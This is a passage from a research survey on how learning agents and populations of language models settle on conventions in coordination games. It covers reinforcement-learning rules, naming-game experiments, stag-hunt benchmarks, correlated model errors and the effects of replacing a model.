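Against a partner who chooses at random, a0 averages −6.3, a1 −7.7 and a2 3.7. For the other agent, b0 averages −6.3, b1 −5.7 and b2 1.7. The learners therefore begin with a2 and b2, which gives them 5. The agent playing b2 soon finds that b1 earns 6 against a2. Its partner then finds that a1 earns 7 against b1, and they stay there. They would get 11 from a0 and b0, but both would have to switch at once, because they get −30 if only one does.

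If the agents had only their first two actions, the convention worth 11 would be risk-dominant, because an agent that deviates alone would lose 41 by leaving it and 37 by leaving the convention worth 7. The action for the 11 convention would also have the higher average payoff against a partner exploring at random, at −9.5 compared with −11.5. The third actions change this by giving the learners a safe place to start, from which each improvement leads towards the convention worth 7, although neither agent uses its third action in the end.

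Claus and Boutilier also tested a game in which two conventions are worth 10 and a safe one is worth 2, but agents who aim for different 10s get a penalty *k*. Against a partner who chooses at random, each risky action averages (10 + *k*)/3 and the safe one averages 2/3, so the safe action has the higher average payoff when *k* is below −8. As the penalty grew, the learners reached one of the best conventions less often.

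Some of these learners could see their partner's actions and estimate the reward from each combination of actions, but they did only slightly better in a simple coordination game. In the running example, such an agent could learn that two A-players get 4 each, but it would still value A at 2 if its partner had played A half the time so far.

### When exploration stops, and when it doesn't

Designers usually reduce exploration as training goes on. Claus and Boutilier argued that if exploration fades to nothing, but slowly enough that agents try every action infinitely often, the agents will almost surely settle on an equilibrium. They may stay at a poor one, because leaving it takes several exploratory moves close together, and such clusters become too rare.

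Suppose each of two agents explores independently with probability 1/*t* in round *t*. Each will explore infinitely many times, because these probabilities add up to infinity. The chance that both explore in the same round is 1/*t*², and from round 100 onwards these chances add up to about 1 percent, so the agents will probably never try the other convention together after that. We can't use stochastic stability to predict where such learners end up, because the theory holds the error rate fixed for as long as it takes agents to leave a convention.

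The theory does apply when exploration never stops. One common method, Boltzmann exploration, is logit choice with learned estimates in place of the true payoffs. If the temperature stays fixed and the estimates keep up with what the others are doing, the earlier results about logit choice, which favour all-B, should hold at least roughly.

Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, gives a precise result for another type of learner, the perturbed learning automaton. This learner keeps a probability for each action. After every reward, it shifts probability towards the action it just took, in proportion to the reward. With a step size of 0.06 and a reward of 4, for example, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.62. Occasionally the learner ignores these probabilities and chooses at random.

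The method requires positive payoffs, so we add 1 to every payoff in the running example. All-B is then the only stochastically stable state for two such learners. If both have been playing A and one tries B by chance, that learner still gets 4 instead of 5, which strongly reinforces B. But if both have been playing B and one tries A, that learner gets only 1, which hardly reinforces A.

### Counting up one's own rewards

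Computer scientists studied conventions among learning agents well before current methods existed. In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) wanted rules that rely only on an agent's own experience and work in games the designer couldn't foresee. Under their main rule, an agent switches actions if the other action has earned it a higher total reward than its current one over the last *m* rounds.

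In one test, 100 agents met in random pairs, gaining 1 if they matched and losing 1 if they didn't. They reached a convention almost as fast as any such rule could. The minimum number of meetings grows like *n* log *n* for *n* agents, because some begin with the wrong action and random pairing takes that long to reach them all. More than 85 percent of the agents agreed within 800 meetings in 3,010 of 4,000 trials when they had full memory, and in 3,298 when they cleared their memories after each switch. Zschache (2017) later found that simulated agents using a more realistic model of human reinforcement learning could also establish conventions, though the payoffs and the network affected how well they did.

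Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that under their rule a population eventually reaches a convention and never leaves it. But the theorem excludes games with two positive conventions of unequal value, including the running example. In that example, if no agent has any earlier experience, each agent keeps its first action forever, because its total payoff from that action is at least 0 and its total from the other is exactly 0.

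Subtracting 2.5 from every payoff leaves all the best responses unchanged, but two B-players now lose 0.5 each and two A-players gain 1.5 each. The theorem then guarantees all-A if the agents' memories are long enough. If we subtract only 1, two B-players still gain 1 each, so all-B can last.

The amount we subtract separates good rewards from bad ones, much like the aspiration level of Binmore and Samuelson's imitators. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggested that agents might set this amount themselves from the average payoff so far. But we can infer little about speed from their guarantee. The same rule eventually produces cooperation in their version of the prisoner's dilemma, but so slowly that they considered it useless for most practical purposes.

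### Changing what the agents learn from

A designer can instead change the rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent a weight of 1 − α on its own reward and α on its partner's. In the running example, this lowers the agent's switching threshold to

*x*\* = 2/3 − α.

An agent with α above 1/6 prefers A against a random partner. At α = 1/2, the agent maximises the sum of both payoffs, which gives the threshold of 1/6 found earlier.

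Making one agent prosocial can be enough. That agent learns A, and its selfish partner then finds that A earns more against an A-player. But the selfish partner starts by learning B, and if it plays A less than a sixth of the time before the prosocial agent has settled, both end up playing B. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments, one prosocial agent in a pair helped almost as much as two, though neither arrangement always succeeded. Prosocial agents also reached good outcomes more often in grid games and an Atari game, where they had to learn sequences of moves.

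In groups of five, the results depended on who interacted with whom. A prosocial agent at the centre of a star network had a large effect, but several prosocial agents could fail to help when everyone played with everyone. The switching threshold may explain this difference. In the running example, an agent at the edge of a star plays only with the centre, so it follows the centre's choice. An agent in a fully connected group of five plays A only if at least three of its four partners do.

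Zhenggang Tang and colleagues proposed reward randomisation in 2021. The method trains agents in many versions of a game with randomly altered rewards, keeps the strategies that do best in the original game, and trains those further. Suppose in one version of the running example, a B-player gets only 1 from an A-player. Against a random partner, A then averages 2 and B averages 1.5, so the agents learn A. They keep playing A when the original payoffs return. Tang and colleagues used this method to find cooperative strategies that ordinary policy-gradient learners usually missed in games like the stag hunt.

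Pareto Actor-Critic changes what an agent assumes about the others, without changing the rewards. Each agent values its actions as if the other agents would respond in the way that is best for it. A is then worth 4 and B is worth 3, whatever the partner has been doing. This makes sense if all the agents have the same favourite outcome. Christianos and colleagues report that the method found the best equilibrium in all 21 two-by-two games of that kind and in three larger games from Claus and Boutilier's work. They also report that it was the only one of eight algorithms to solve all three of the more complex tasks they tested.

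Claus and Boutilier had already tried a similar kind of optimism. It did badly in the game with two conventions worth 10, because the two agents could choose different conventions, each expecting the other to match. When they weighted the optimistic value by how often the partner had made the matching choice, the agents reached a best convention every time. Pareto Actor-Critic has a related weakness when a trained agent is paired with an unfamiliar partner, since it will play A even if that partner always plays B.

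Making learners risk-seeking also favours the better convention, as Mohammadi and colleagues showed, although it didn't guarantee a quick change.

### Rules that make the better outcome stochastically stable

In 2014, Jason Marden, Peyton Young and Lucy Pao published a learning rule whose long-run outcome is the one with the highest total payoff. Each agent remembers a benchmark action and the payoff it brought, and is either "content" or "discontent". A content agent tries a different action with probability ε^*c*, where *c* is at least the number of agents, and otherwise repeats its benchmark action. A discontent agent chooses at random.

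When a content agent's action or payoff differs from its benchmark, it takes the new action and payoff as its benchmark. It then stays content with probability ε^(1−*u*), where *u* is the payoff scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Otherwise it becomes discontent. The same formula gives a discontent agent's probability of becoming content in each round, so higher payoffs make this more likely.

Dividing the running example's payoffs by 5 puts them on this scale. Two discontent agents who both try A each become content with probability ε^0.2, so both become content with probability ε^0.4. If they both try B, that joint probability is ε^1.2. Either convention usually breaks down after a single experiment, because the experiment changes both agents' payoffs and makes them discontent. All-A and all-B are therefore equally hard to leave, but all-A is much easier to enter. At ε = 0.01, the agents spend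 about 40 times as long at all-A as at all-B.

Under this rule, however, larger groups take a long time to leave all-B. Two agents would leave about once in 5,000 rounds if *c* is 2. With ten agents, *c* must be at least 10, and the wait is around 10¹⁹ rounds. The rule also has trouble with noisy rewards, because agents react to any change in payoff.

Chasparis designed a rule that tolerates small amounts of noise. It adds an aspiration level, a slow running average of past rewards, to the learning automaton described earlier. When a reward is below this level, the agent shifts much less probability towards the action it just took.

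With 1 added to each payoff, an agent at all-A usually gets 5. If it tries B by chance, it now gets 4, which is less than usual and barely reinforces B. An agent that tries A at all-B also gets less than usual. Both conventions are then about equally hard to leave, so the outcome depends on what happens after a mismatch. The B-player gets 5 if it switches to A, while the A-player gets only 3 if it switches to B. The larger reward makes the agents more likely to settle on A. Chasparis proved that all-A is the only stochastically stable state for two such learners, even when all-B is risk-dominant.

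Simulations were consistent with this. In a game with payoffs 5, 1, 3 and 4, where the convention worth 4 was risk-dominant, learners with aspirations played the better convention increasingly often as the runs got longer. Learners without aspirations seldom played it.

But it is doubtful that the rare escapes in the proof explain the simulations. Chasparis's approximation for the chance that one random departure from a convention takes hold is about

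exp(−1.64 / (*sh*)),

where *s* is the step size and *h* is the smallest reinforcement after a disappointing reward. The simulations used 0.06 and 0.04, which makes this chance less than 10⁻²⁹⁰. The learners often reached the better convention early in a run, so they probably got there before their choices had settled, or through repeated random departures.

The rules differ in what they require:

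| Rule | What an agent has to observe | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary Q-learning or policy gradient** | Its own rewards | Tends to reach all-B from a random start |
| **Total past rewards** | Its own rewards | Outcome depends on the zero point, and some games take very long |
| **Prosocial rewards** | Its own and its partners' rewards | A few prosocial agents may not move a connected group |
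| **Reward randomisation** | Nothing extra, but the designer must be able to alter the game | Many training runs |
| **Pareto Actor-Critic** | Everyone's actions during training, only its own observations afterwards | Joint actions grow exponentially with the number of agents |
| **Content and discontent agents** | Its own actions and rewards, without noise | Waits grow exponentially with the number of agents |
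| **Automata with aspirations** | Its own rewards, with a little noise | Smaller steps make the result more reliable but slower |

Pareto Actor-Critic considers the agents' joint actions, and ten agents with two actions each already have 1,024 of them. Christianos and colleagues built an approximate version for larger groups, which came second to the full method in their tests.

### Pairs of different learners

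In most of these experiments, every agent uses the same learning rule. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulated mixed pairs in a stag hunt. Two hunters who chose the stag got 3 each, and two who chose the hare got 1 each. If their choices differed, the stag hunter got 0 and the hare hunter got 2.

Some agents were ordinary Q-learners. The others simulated people using prospect theory, a model in which losses count for more than equal gains. One kind learned from experience, while the other knew the payoffs and assumed that its partner would choose the best response to whatever it did.

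When the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, pairs of Q-learners settled on the hare, while most other pairs settled on the stag. Pairs with an informed agent did so because that agent expects 3 from the stag and 1 from the hare. It therefore always hunts the stag, and a learning partner does best to hunt it too. The informed agent's expectation is much like the optimism of Pareto Actor-Critic. Results varied more among pairs made up only of learners. Two simulated people who learned usually settled on the stag, but under one way of setting their reference point for gains and losses, they chose each action about half the time.

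Risk dominance can't explain why the Q-learners chose the hare, because both actions average 1.5 against a random partner and the switching threshold is therefore exactly one half. Nothing in the payoffs favours the hare, and small differences early in learning could have tipped the pair either way.

Remembering the last two rounds didn't help the Q-learners coordinate. With this memory, they chose the stag about half the time. If their choices were independent, they would average 1.5 each, instead of the 3 they could have earned. Their estimates for the two actions were equal, and agents in the simulation chose at random when their estimates were nearly tied. The mixed outcome may therefore come more from this tie-breaking rule than from anything the agents learned about each other.

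## Which conventions do populations of language models settle on?

Copies of a language model that meet in random pairs soon agree on a convention, even though each sees only its own last few interactions. Which convention they reach depends on how the model reacts to matches and mismatches, and we often can't predict it by questioning one agent. All the conventions in the main experiments have the same payoff, so the experiments show how a population selects a convention and how firmly it keeps it, but not whether it would settle on a worse one. Models differ greatly in how often they choose a better action over a safer one, but the evidence comes from single decisions and pairs of agents, not populations.

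### Agreeing on a name

In the naming game, agents meet in random pairs and earn points for choosing the same word, but nobody tells them to agree as a group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran this game with 24 copies of the same model and a list of ten letters to choose from. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Before each choice, an agent saw a record of its last five interactions, with both letters, the results and its score. The instructions didn't mention a population or explain how agents got their partners.

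Early pairs seldom matched, because agents with no memories spread their choices over the list. But with three of the four models, the whole population agreed on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest of the four, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also agreed, in about as many rounds, and so did populations that could choose any of the 26 letters.

All the letters carried the same reward, but some became the convention far more often than others. Sometimes this was because agents favoured a letter from the start. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, most began with A and the population followed. The list of ten letters didn't include A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents with no memories showed no significant preference among those ten, yet their populations still favoured certain letters. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias.

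Researchers traced the origin of the bias using a version of the game with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memories chose M 50.8 percent of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. After one match, an agent repeated its letter 99 percent of the time. After one mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97 percent of the time. Neither letter had a clear advantage up to this point.

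The difference appeared in the third choice. An agent that played M and met a Q-player, then switched to Q and met an M-player, went back to M 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Averaged over the most likely histories, agents chose M 56 percent of the time on their third turn. Agents then met M more often, which made them more likely to choose it again.

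Blume's result that the risk-dominant convention prevails requires a choice rule that treats both actions alike, and these agents don't follow one. With equal payoffs neither letter is risk-dominant, so even a slight asymmetry in the rule can decide the outcome. After two matches on M, the agents mistakenly chose Q about 0.1 percent of the time, while after two matches on Q they mistakenly chose M about 1.1 percent of the time. These error rates depend on the current convention, as in Bergin and Lipman's theorem, but here they were measured.

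### Training data or interaction?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the agents might be reproducing experiments described in their training data. If a model can identify the naming game and has learned that participants usually agree, we can infer little about interaction from its agreement. They also considered it trivial that agents converge when they repeat whatever worked last time.

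Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models don't seem to recognise that the experiment is about populations. When they described the game to several models and asked who the opponent was, every model answered that it was a single player. They also pointed out that repeating a successful name can prevent wider agreement, because different pairs succeed with different names.

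The Llama 3.1 figures strengthen that second point. If agents always repeated their letter after a match and took their partner's letter after a mismatch, two mismatched agents would swap letters. The number of agents using each letter would never change, so the population would never agree. Agreement must therefore come from how agents use longer histories.

Training data could still matter in a simpler way, because copies of one model have the same preferences and might agree without learning anything from each other. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found signs of this among twelve small open-weight models, ten of which usually formed a convention. In five of them, each of the first twenty interactions was a match on the first name in the list. All the agents had seen the same names in the same order.

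Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own random ordering of the names. Those five models took between 75 and 129 interactions to reach a convention, up from 50, the fewest the test could detect. They still settled on the same name as before, so they shared a preference for the name itself as well as a habit of using the list's order. In a standard simulation, agents with no preferences took a median of 2,076 interactions to agree.

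Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the list for each agent, so its order can't explain their results. A shared first preference also can't fully explain the results for populations of Claude agents, whose first choices were close to uniform. Both sides therefore seem partly right. A strong shared preference can establish a convention almost at once, but when it is weak or absent, agents have to reach one by interacting.

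Whether a population of language models settles on a convention at all can depend on details unrelated to the game. In Bin Tareaf's tests, Phi-3 agents formed a convention in 90 percent of runs when the instructions described their character in a sentence, and in none when the same description was in a table. Agents using a small Llama 3.1 model never formed a convention under the standard instructions but always did when given a self-interested character.

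### Why larger populations are more predictable

To study populations too large to run directly, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, read out the probability that each of four models would choose each word, given each possible memory. With two words and room for five interactions, an agent can have 1,365 different memories, including partly full ones. The researchers could then use these probabilities to simulate any number of agents without running the models again. These probabilities are close to what a long-run prediction requires.

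In tests of eleven word pairs that tend to reveal social bias, interaction between agents sometimes strengthened a single agent's preference, sometimes created one where there had been none, and sometimes reversed it. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more leaned towards "gay". With "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, but populations of Qwen and Phi agents favoured "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "his".

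Larger populations settled on the same word in more of their runs. In small populations, a word that happened to be popular in the first few interactions quickly took over. Such luck matters less in large populations. As Flint and colleagues increased the number of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63 percent to 72, 98 and then 100 percent. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one pair of words in Llama and about 10,000 for one pair in Qwen.

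Basins of attraction explain this pattern. The agents all start with empty memories, and the average path from there leads to one convention. A large population stays close to this path, as Benaïm and Weibull proved for many learning rules, but a small one can stray into the other convention's basin before its choices settle. Chance can likewise decide which convention a small group of best responders reaches when they start at random.

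The simulations ended as soon as the agents agreed, so they show which convention comes first, but not how long it lasts or whether it is stochastically stable. Flint and colleagues also examined whether each convention would survive a small disturbance, using equations for an infinitely large population, in which chance averages out. The favoured convention was stable for most models and word pairs. The disfavoured one was stable in some cases but not others.

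That difference matters for lock-in because a handful of mistakes can overturn an unstable convention, however large the population is. Each deviation leads, on average, to more than one further deviation. Flint Ashery and colleagues appear to have seen this in their earlier experiments, where Llama 3.1 populations that began in full agreement on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one by themselves.

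If the disfavoured convention is stable, small disturbances die out. A large population that starts there, perhaps because a designer filled the agents' memories with examples of it, could keep it for a very long time. A new population of the same agents with empty memories would never choose it, so running many new populations would not reveal every convention that an existing population could be stuck with.

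How firmly a convention holds also depends on which convention it competes with. For one pair of words in a DeepSeek model, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Indirect tipping* that a group who never change their word can convert everyone else if they make up 3 percent of the population. By their calculation, reversing the change takes a group of more than 63 percent.

Some populations had no stable convention to settle on. Large groups of Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more" often failed to agree, and according to the equations, a small disturbance would upset a convention of using either word. This can't happen with best responders in a coordination game, because their conventions are stable by definition.

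### What the agents respond to

A population's behaviour depends on the rule its agents follow, and researchers can estimate that rule from the agents' choices. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 naming games with agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each game placed 16 agents on a fixed network, where each had three neighbours and chose among ten letters. A game lasted 1,600 interactions, and the agents remembered their last two, five or ten.

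Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared two explanations of the agents' choices. Under fictitious play, an agent uses its recent partners' choices to estimate how likely its current partner is to choose each letter, and favours the letter with the highest expected payoff. Under reinforcement learning, it favours the letter that has earned it the most on average. Both models used logit choice, with a temperature fitted to each run.

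Fictitious play fitted better at every memory length, by the widest margin when agents remembered only two interactions. This makes sense with ten letters, because after a mismatch an agent that tracks only its own payoffs learns which letter to avoid, whereas one that tracks its partners' choices also learns which letter to try. The agents therefore resembled the players in Young's adaptive play, who respond to a few remembered cases, more than reinforcement learners, who know only their own rewards. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini made the same choice as Gemini in about 95 percent of 240 sampled situations, so the rule probably isn't specific to one model.

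It can't be the whole explanation for every model, though. If an agent always chose the word its last five partners used most often, one partner's deviation would never make it switch words, and every convention would be stable. The unstable conventions that Flint and colleagues found must come from models that give extra weight to recent events or to certain words.

The structure of the network and the length of the agents' memory affected how widely they agreed. On networks with short paths and little clustering, pairs matched 99.6 percent of the time by the end if agents remembered two interactions, but only 85 percent if they remembered ten. Agents with long memories kept responding to choices their partners had already abandoned. On every kind of network, more conventions survived when memories were longer, and more survived on clustered networks than on the others.

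Increasing memory from two to ten cut the time populations took to settle on clustered networks from about 930 interactions to 190, but raised it on less clustered networks from about 420 to 615. The clustered populations with long memories settled sooner into a lasting patchwork rather than general agreement. Neighbours mostly matched, but different groups used different letters.

Such a patchwork is easy to explain when all letters earn the same reward, because an agent with three neighbours does best to use the letter that two of them use. A group can therefore keep its own letter if every member has two neighbours inside the group. Agents who link different groups will often fail to match, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that they did. But on Ellison's ring, the risk-dominant action spread across such borders because an agent with one neighbour using each action preferred it.

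Equal payoffs also make it impossible to tell whether agents calculate expected payoffs or ignore payoffs and copy the majority, which may be the most important feature of their rule. When every match pays the same, the best response is the most common remembered choice, so both kinds of agent behave identically. They would differ in the running example. If three of an agent's last five partners played A, copying the majority leads to A, but the best response is B, because 60 percent is below the two-thirds threshold.

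Suppose that a large population plays the running example in random pairs and that each agent best-responds to its last five partners' choices. An agent then plays A only if at least four of those five played A. If a share *x* of the population plays A, the chance of this is

5*x*⁴(1 − *x*) + *x*⁵.

When 80 percent play A, only 74 percent of agents will have seen enough A-players, so A declines. The chance is larger than *x* only when *x* is above 87 percent. The same calculation for other memory lengths gives these figures:

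| Partners remembered | A-players needed among them | Share that must play A for A to spread |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | A can't spread |
| **5** | 4 | 87% |
| **10** | 7 | 73% |
| **Very many** | Two thirds | 67% |

If agents instead copied the majority of their last five partners, A would spread from any share above one half. Short memories helped the Gemini agents agree on a letter, but if such agents best-respond to unequal payoffs, short memories will make it harder for them to reach the better convention. A naming game with the payoffs of the running example would show whether they copy the majority or best-respond.

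### Games with a better and a safer outcome

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, usually for ten rounds with the same partner. One game has the same payoffs as the running example. Across all the coordination games, the models matched their partner's choice in 62 to 85 percent of rounds, a fairly narrow range.

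But this measure doesn't separate good conventions from bad ones, because two agents who always play B match as often as two who always play A. It also includes a game in which one player wins by avoiding a match, so we can't infer from it that the models would reach the better convention. Nine of the most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, such as always choosing the same option. These games test how a model responds to a partner, but not which convention two models would settle on together.

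The models differed much more in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating raises the partner's payoff but lowers the player's own. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 percent. These figures don't carry over directly to the running example, because an agent at all-A gives up nothing by playing A. They may still matter, because an agent that cares about its partner's payoff needs less assurance that its partner will play A before it plays A itself.

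Claude Opus 4.6 also tended to copy its partner, cooperating after 93 percent of the partner's cooperative moves and after fewer than 5 percent of its other moves. In the running example, two agents that behaved like this would keep whichever convention they started with. If one started with A and the other with B, they would keep swapping actions and rarely match. Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round, so two copies would probably start well, with both playing A, if they treated A as the cooperative move.

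The habit of defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma could damage a good convention. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. At all-A, a player gains nothing by switching, even in the last round, but models may do it anyway. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always more profitable, and Qwen3-32B still stopped cooperating in 32 percent of final rounds after cooperating in all the earlier ones.

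A result for one model may not hold for its successor, so researchers would have to measure a population's behavior again after changing the model. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50 to 1.5 percent between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8 to 57 percent between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash.

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, measured the choice between a better and a safer outcome directly. Their benchmark includes 317 stag hunts, written as realistic stories about AI risks, such as whether to adopt a safety practice that works only if others adopt it too. Two copies of the same model each made one choice without communicating. On average over 15 models, they reached the better outcome 57 percent of the time. The range was wide:

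| Model | Stag hunts with the better outcome |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 85% |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 85% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 79% |
| **Claude 4.5 Opus** | 70% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 55% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 31% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 26% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 20% |

More capable models didn't do consistently better. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, reached the better outcome more than twice as often as GPT-5.2. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model prefers the safe action, because the other results include games in which the two copies failed to match as well as games in which both played safe. The switching threshold also varies between stories, and in some stag hunts the better action is risk-dominant too.

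The agents could sometimes use superficial cues to match each other. In simple coordination games with explicit payoffs, two copies of a model made the same choice about 85 percent of the time. The rate fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points when Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order of the options. Similarly, Bin Tareaf's agents took longer to agree when they saw different lists.

Cobben and colleagues also told agents that a trusted mediator was privately recommending actions to both players. This raised the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by 31 points across all six kinds of game in the benchmark. A mediator should be especially useful in a stag hunt, because an agent who trusts that her partner has also been advised to play A no longer needs to fear being the only one to play it. But the average doesn't show how much of the gain came from stag hunts.

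A single choice shows at most where a population would start. When Cobben and colleagues repeated a sample of their scenarios five times, 92 percent of the results matched the model's usual result for that scenario. Copies of one model would therefore more often start with nearly all of them playing the same action, the better one in some situations and the safer one in others, so an average of 57 percent doesn't mean that 57 percent of a population would play A. If the copies then learned by best response, most of these populations would stay where they started.

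The learning rule matters more when a population contains several models. Suppose 60 of 100 agents run on a model that starts with A, and the other 40 on one that starts with B. If they all copy the most common choice among their last five partners, A will probably spread to everyone, but if they best-respond to those same five choices, everyone will move to B.

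## Which assumptions of the theory hold for AI agents?

The theory's assumption that agents make mistakes independently fits AI agents worst. Copies of one model tend to fail at the same tasks, and models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. The theory's predictions that conventions take a long time to change and that the risk-dominant one is selected depend on independence, because they come from multiplying the probabilities of separate mistakes. The theory also assumes that agents can always err, look only at the present, perceive payoffs correctly, belong to a fixed population and have nobody directing them. Each of these assumptions holds in some deployments and fails in others.

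### Errors that models share

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, both failed on 90 percent of the missions where at least one failed. The overlap was still 83 percent when the copies never saw each other's output, so bad work passed on by the first agent could explain only part of it. The overlap fell to a little over 60 percent when a different model replaced one of the copies. Whether that model came from the same company or another one made no consistent difference.

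*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, while random picks would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so we can't expect agents to become more independent as models improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for forecasts on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

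Shared errors also limit the gain from combining models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. For nearly every question, at least one model chose the right answer. Yet a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

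Some of this agreement arises because some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this effect across 38 models. The remaining agreement was only about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. But the uncorrected figures also matter for a population's conventions, because agents who are all tempted by the same option can move to it together.

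We can't put these figures directly into the theory, because they show that agents fail on the same tasks, and some tasks are harder than others. In a repeated game the task hardly changes, so a bias that all the agents share is a fixed part of their choice rule, like the Llama agents' preference for the letter M. Any measurement of the rule already includes this bias. Shared errors move a population suddenly only when something new affects all the agents at once, such as a news report, a faulty tool or an edit to their instructions.

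Copies also differ by chance, because a language model normally picks its words at random from a probability distribution. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same question at least 30 times and separated the errors that recurred from those that varied. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the varying part became. Flint and colleagues simulated naming games by drawing each agent's word separately, and the results closely matched runs with the model itself. In a closed game, it therefore seems reasonable to assume that agents' choices are independent, given what each agent remembers. That assumption is much less safe for deployed agents that read the same sources.

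### What a common shock does

The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of how often real agents err together. Ten agents who play the running example with an error rate of 0.1 spend about 0.07 percent of their time at all-A. Now suppose that all ten also switch actions together with probability 0.001 per period. The chance of leaving all-A rises only from 0.0128 to 0.0138, but the chance of leaving all-B rises from 0.000009 to 0.00101. The share of time at all-A becomes

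0.00101 / (0.0138 + 0.00101) ≈ 7%.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models this kind of dependence by splitting an agent's failures into a part with a shared cause and an independent part. In the illustration, the shared cause accounts for only 1 percent of each agent's mistakes but makes all-A about a hundred times more common.

In a very large population, independent mistakes almost never upset either convention, so only the common switches matter. They are equally likely in both directions, so the population spends half its time at each convention. Each stay lasts 1,000 periods on average, whether there are a thousand agents or a million.

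Common shocks therefore end both exponential lock-in and selection by counting mistakes. The outcome depends instead on the direction of the shocks. If they move everyone to A with probability *s* and to B with probability *t*, a large population spends a share *s* / (*s* + *t*) of its time at all-A, whatever the payoffs. If a shock instead makes all agents choose at random for one period, about half play A. This is below the two-thirds threshold, so the population goes to all-B every time.

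Economists have studied a milder case, in which everyone's error rate rises and falls together but agents still make their mistakes independently. In *A Note on Varying Mutation Rates in 2 × 2 Coordination Games*, Tieman and Houba (1998) give an example with ten agents whose error rate is 1 in 50 or 1 in 200, with equal probability. The agents spend four times as much of their time at the convention with the smaller basin as they would if the error rate stayed at its average. Houba and Tieman report in *Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Time-Varying Mutation Rates in Coordination Games* that changes in individual agents' error rates have no such effect. In *Evolutionary dynamics with aggregate shocks*, where the whole population shares the shocks, the risk-dominant convention still prevails as shocks and mistakes shrink to zero, but that result depends on exactly how agents adjust.

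Shocks that hit only part of a population bring the counting back. Suppose several models each run an equal share of a large population, and all the agents on one model switch together with probability 0.001 per period, independently of the other models:

| Models | Expected stay at all-A | Expected stay at all-B | Share of time at all-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1,000 periods | 1,000 periods | 1 in 2 |
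| **2** | 500 | 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| **5** | 100,000 | 200 billion | 1 in 2 million |

With two models, one switching is enough to upset all-A, but both have to switch to upset all-B. With five, it takes two to upset all-A and four to upset all-B. A million agents thus behave like a population of two or five, and the safer convention prevails again. This result depends on the models erring independently. If all five switch together once in a million periods, the share of time at all-A rises from 1 in 2 million to about 8 percent.

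### Replacing a model and keeping its records

The theory assumes a fixed population, or one whose members leave one at a time, but a company can replace the model behind all its agents overnight. If a period is a day, a probability of 0.001 means about one common switch every three years, and companies replace their models more often than that. Most replacements may not change the convention, but an occasional one that does would be enough to produce that rate.

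The evidence on this is indirect because it comes from comparing populations that each ran on a single model. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen populations favoured opposite words from the pair "her" and "his", so replacing one model with the other and clearing the agents' memories would probably reverse the convention.

If the agents keep their memories, the outcome depends on whether the old convention is stable for the new model. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint and colleagues found a pair of words for which DeepSeek populations abandoned one convention spontaneously, and no committed group of any size could restore it. Models differed in which word was stronger and by how much. A convention that is stable under one model could therefore collapse under its successor without any agent making a mistake.

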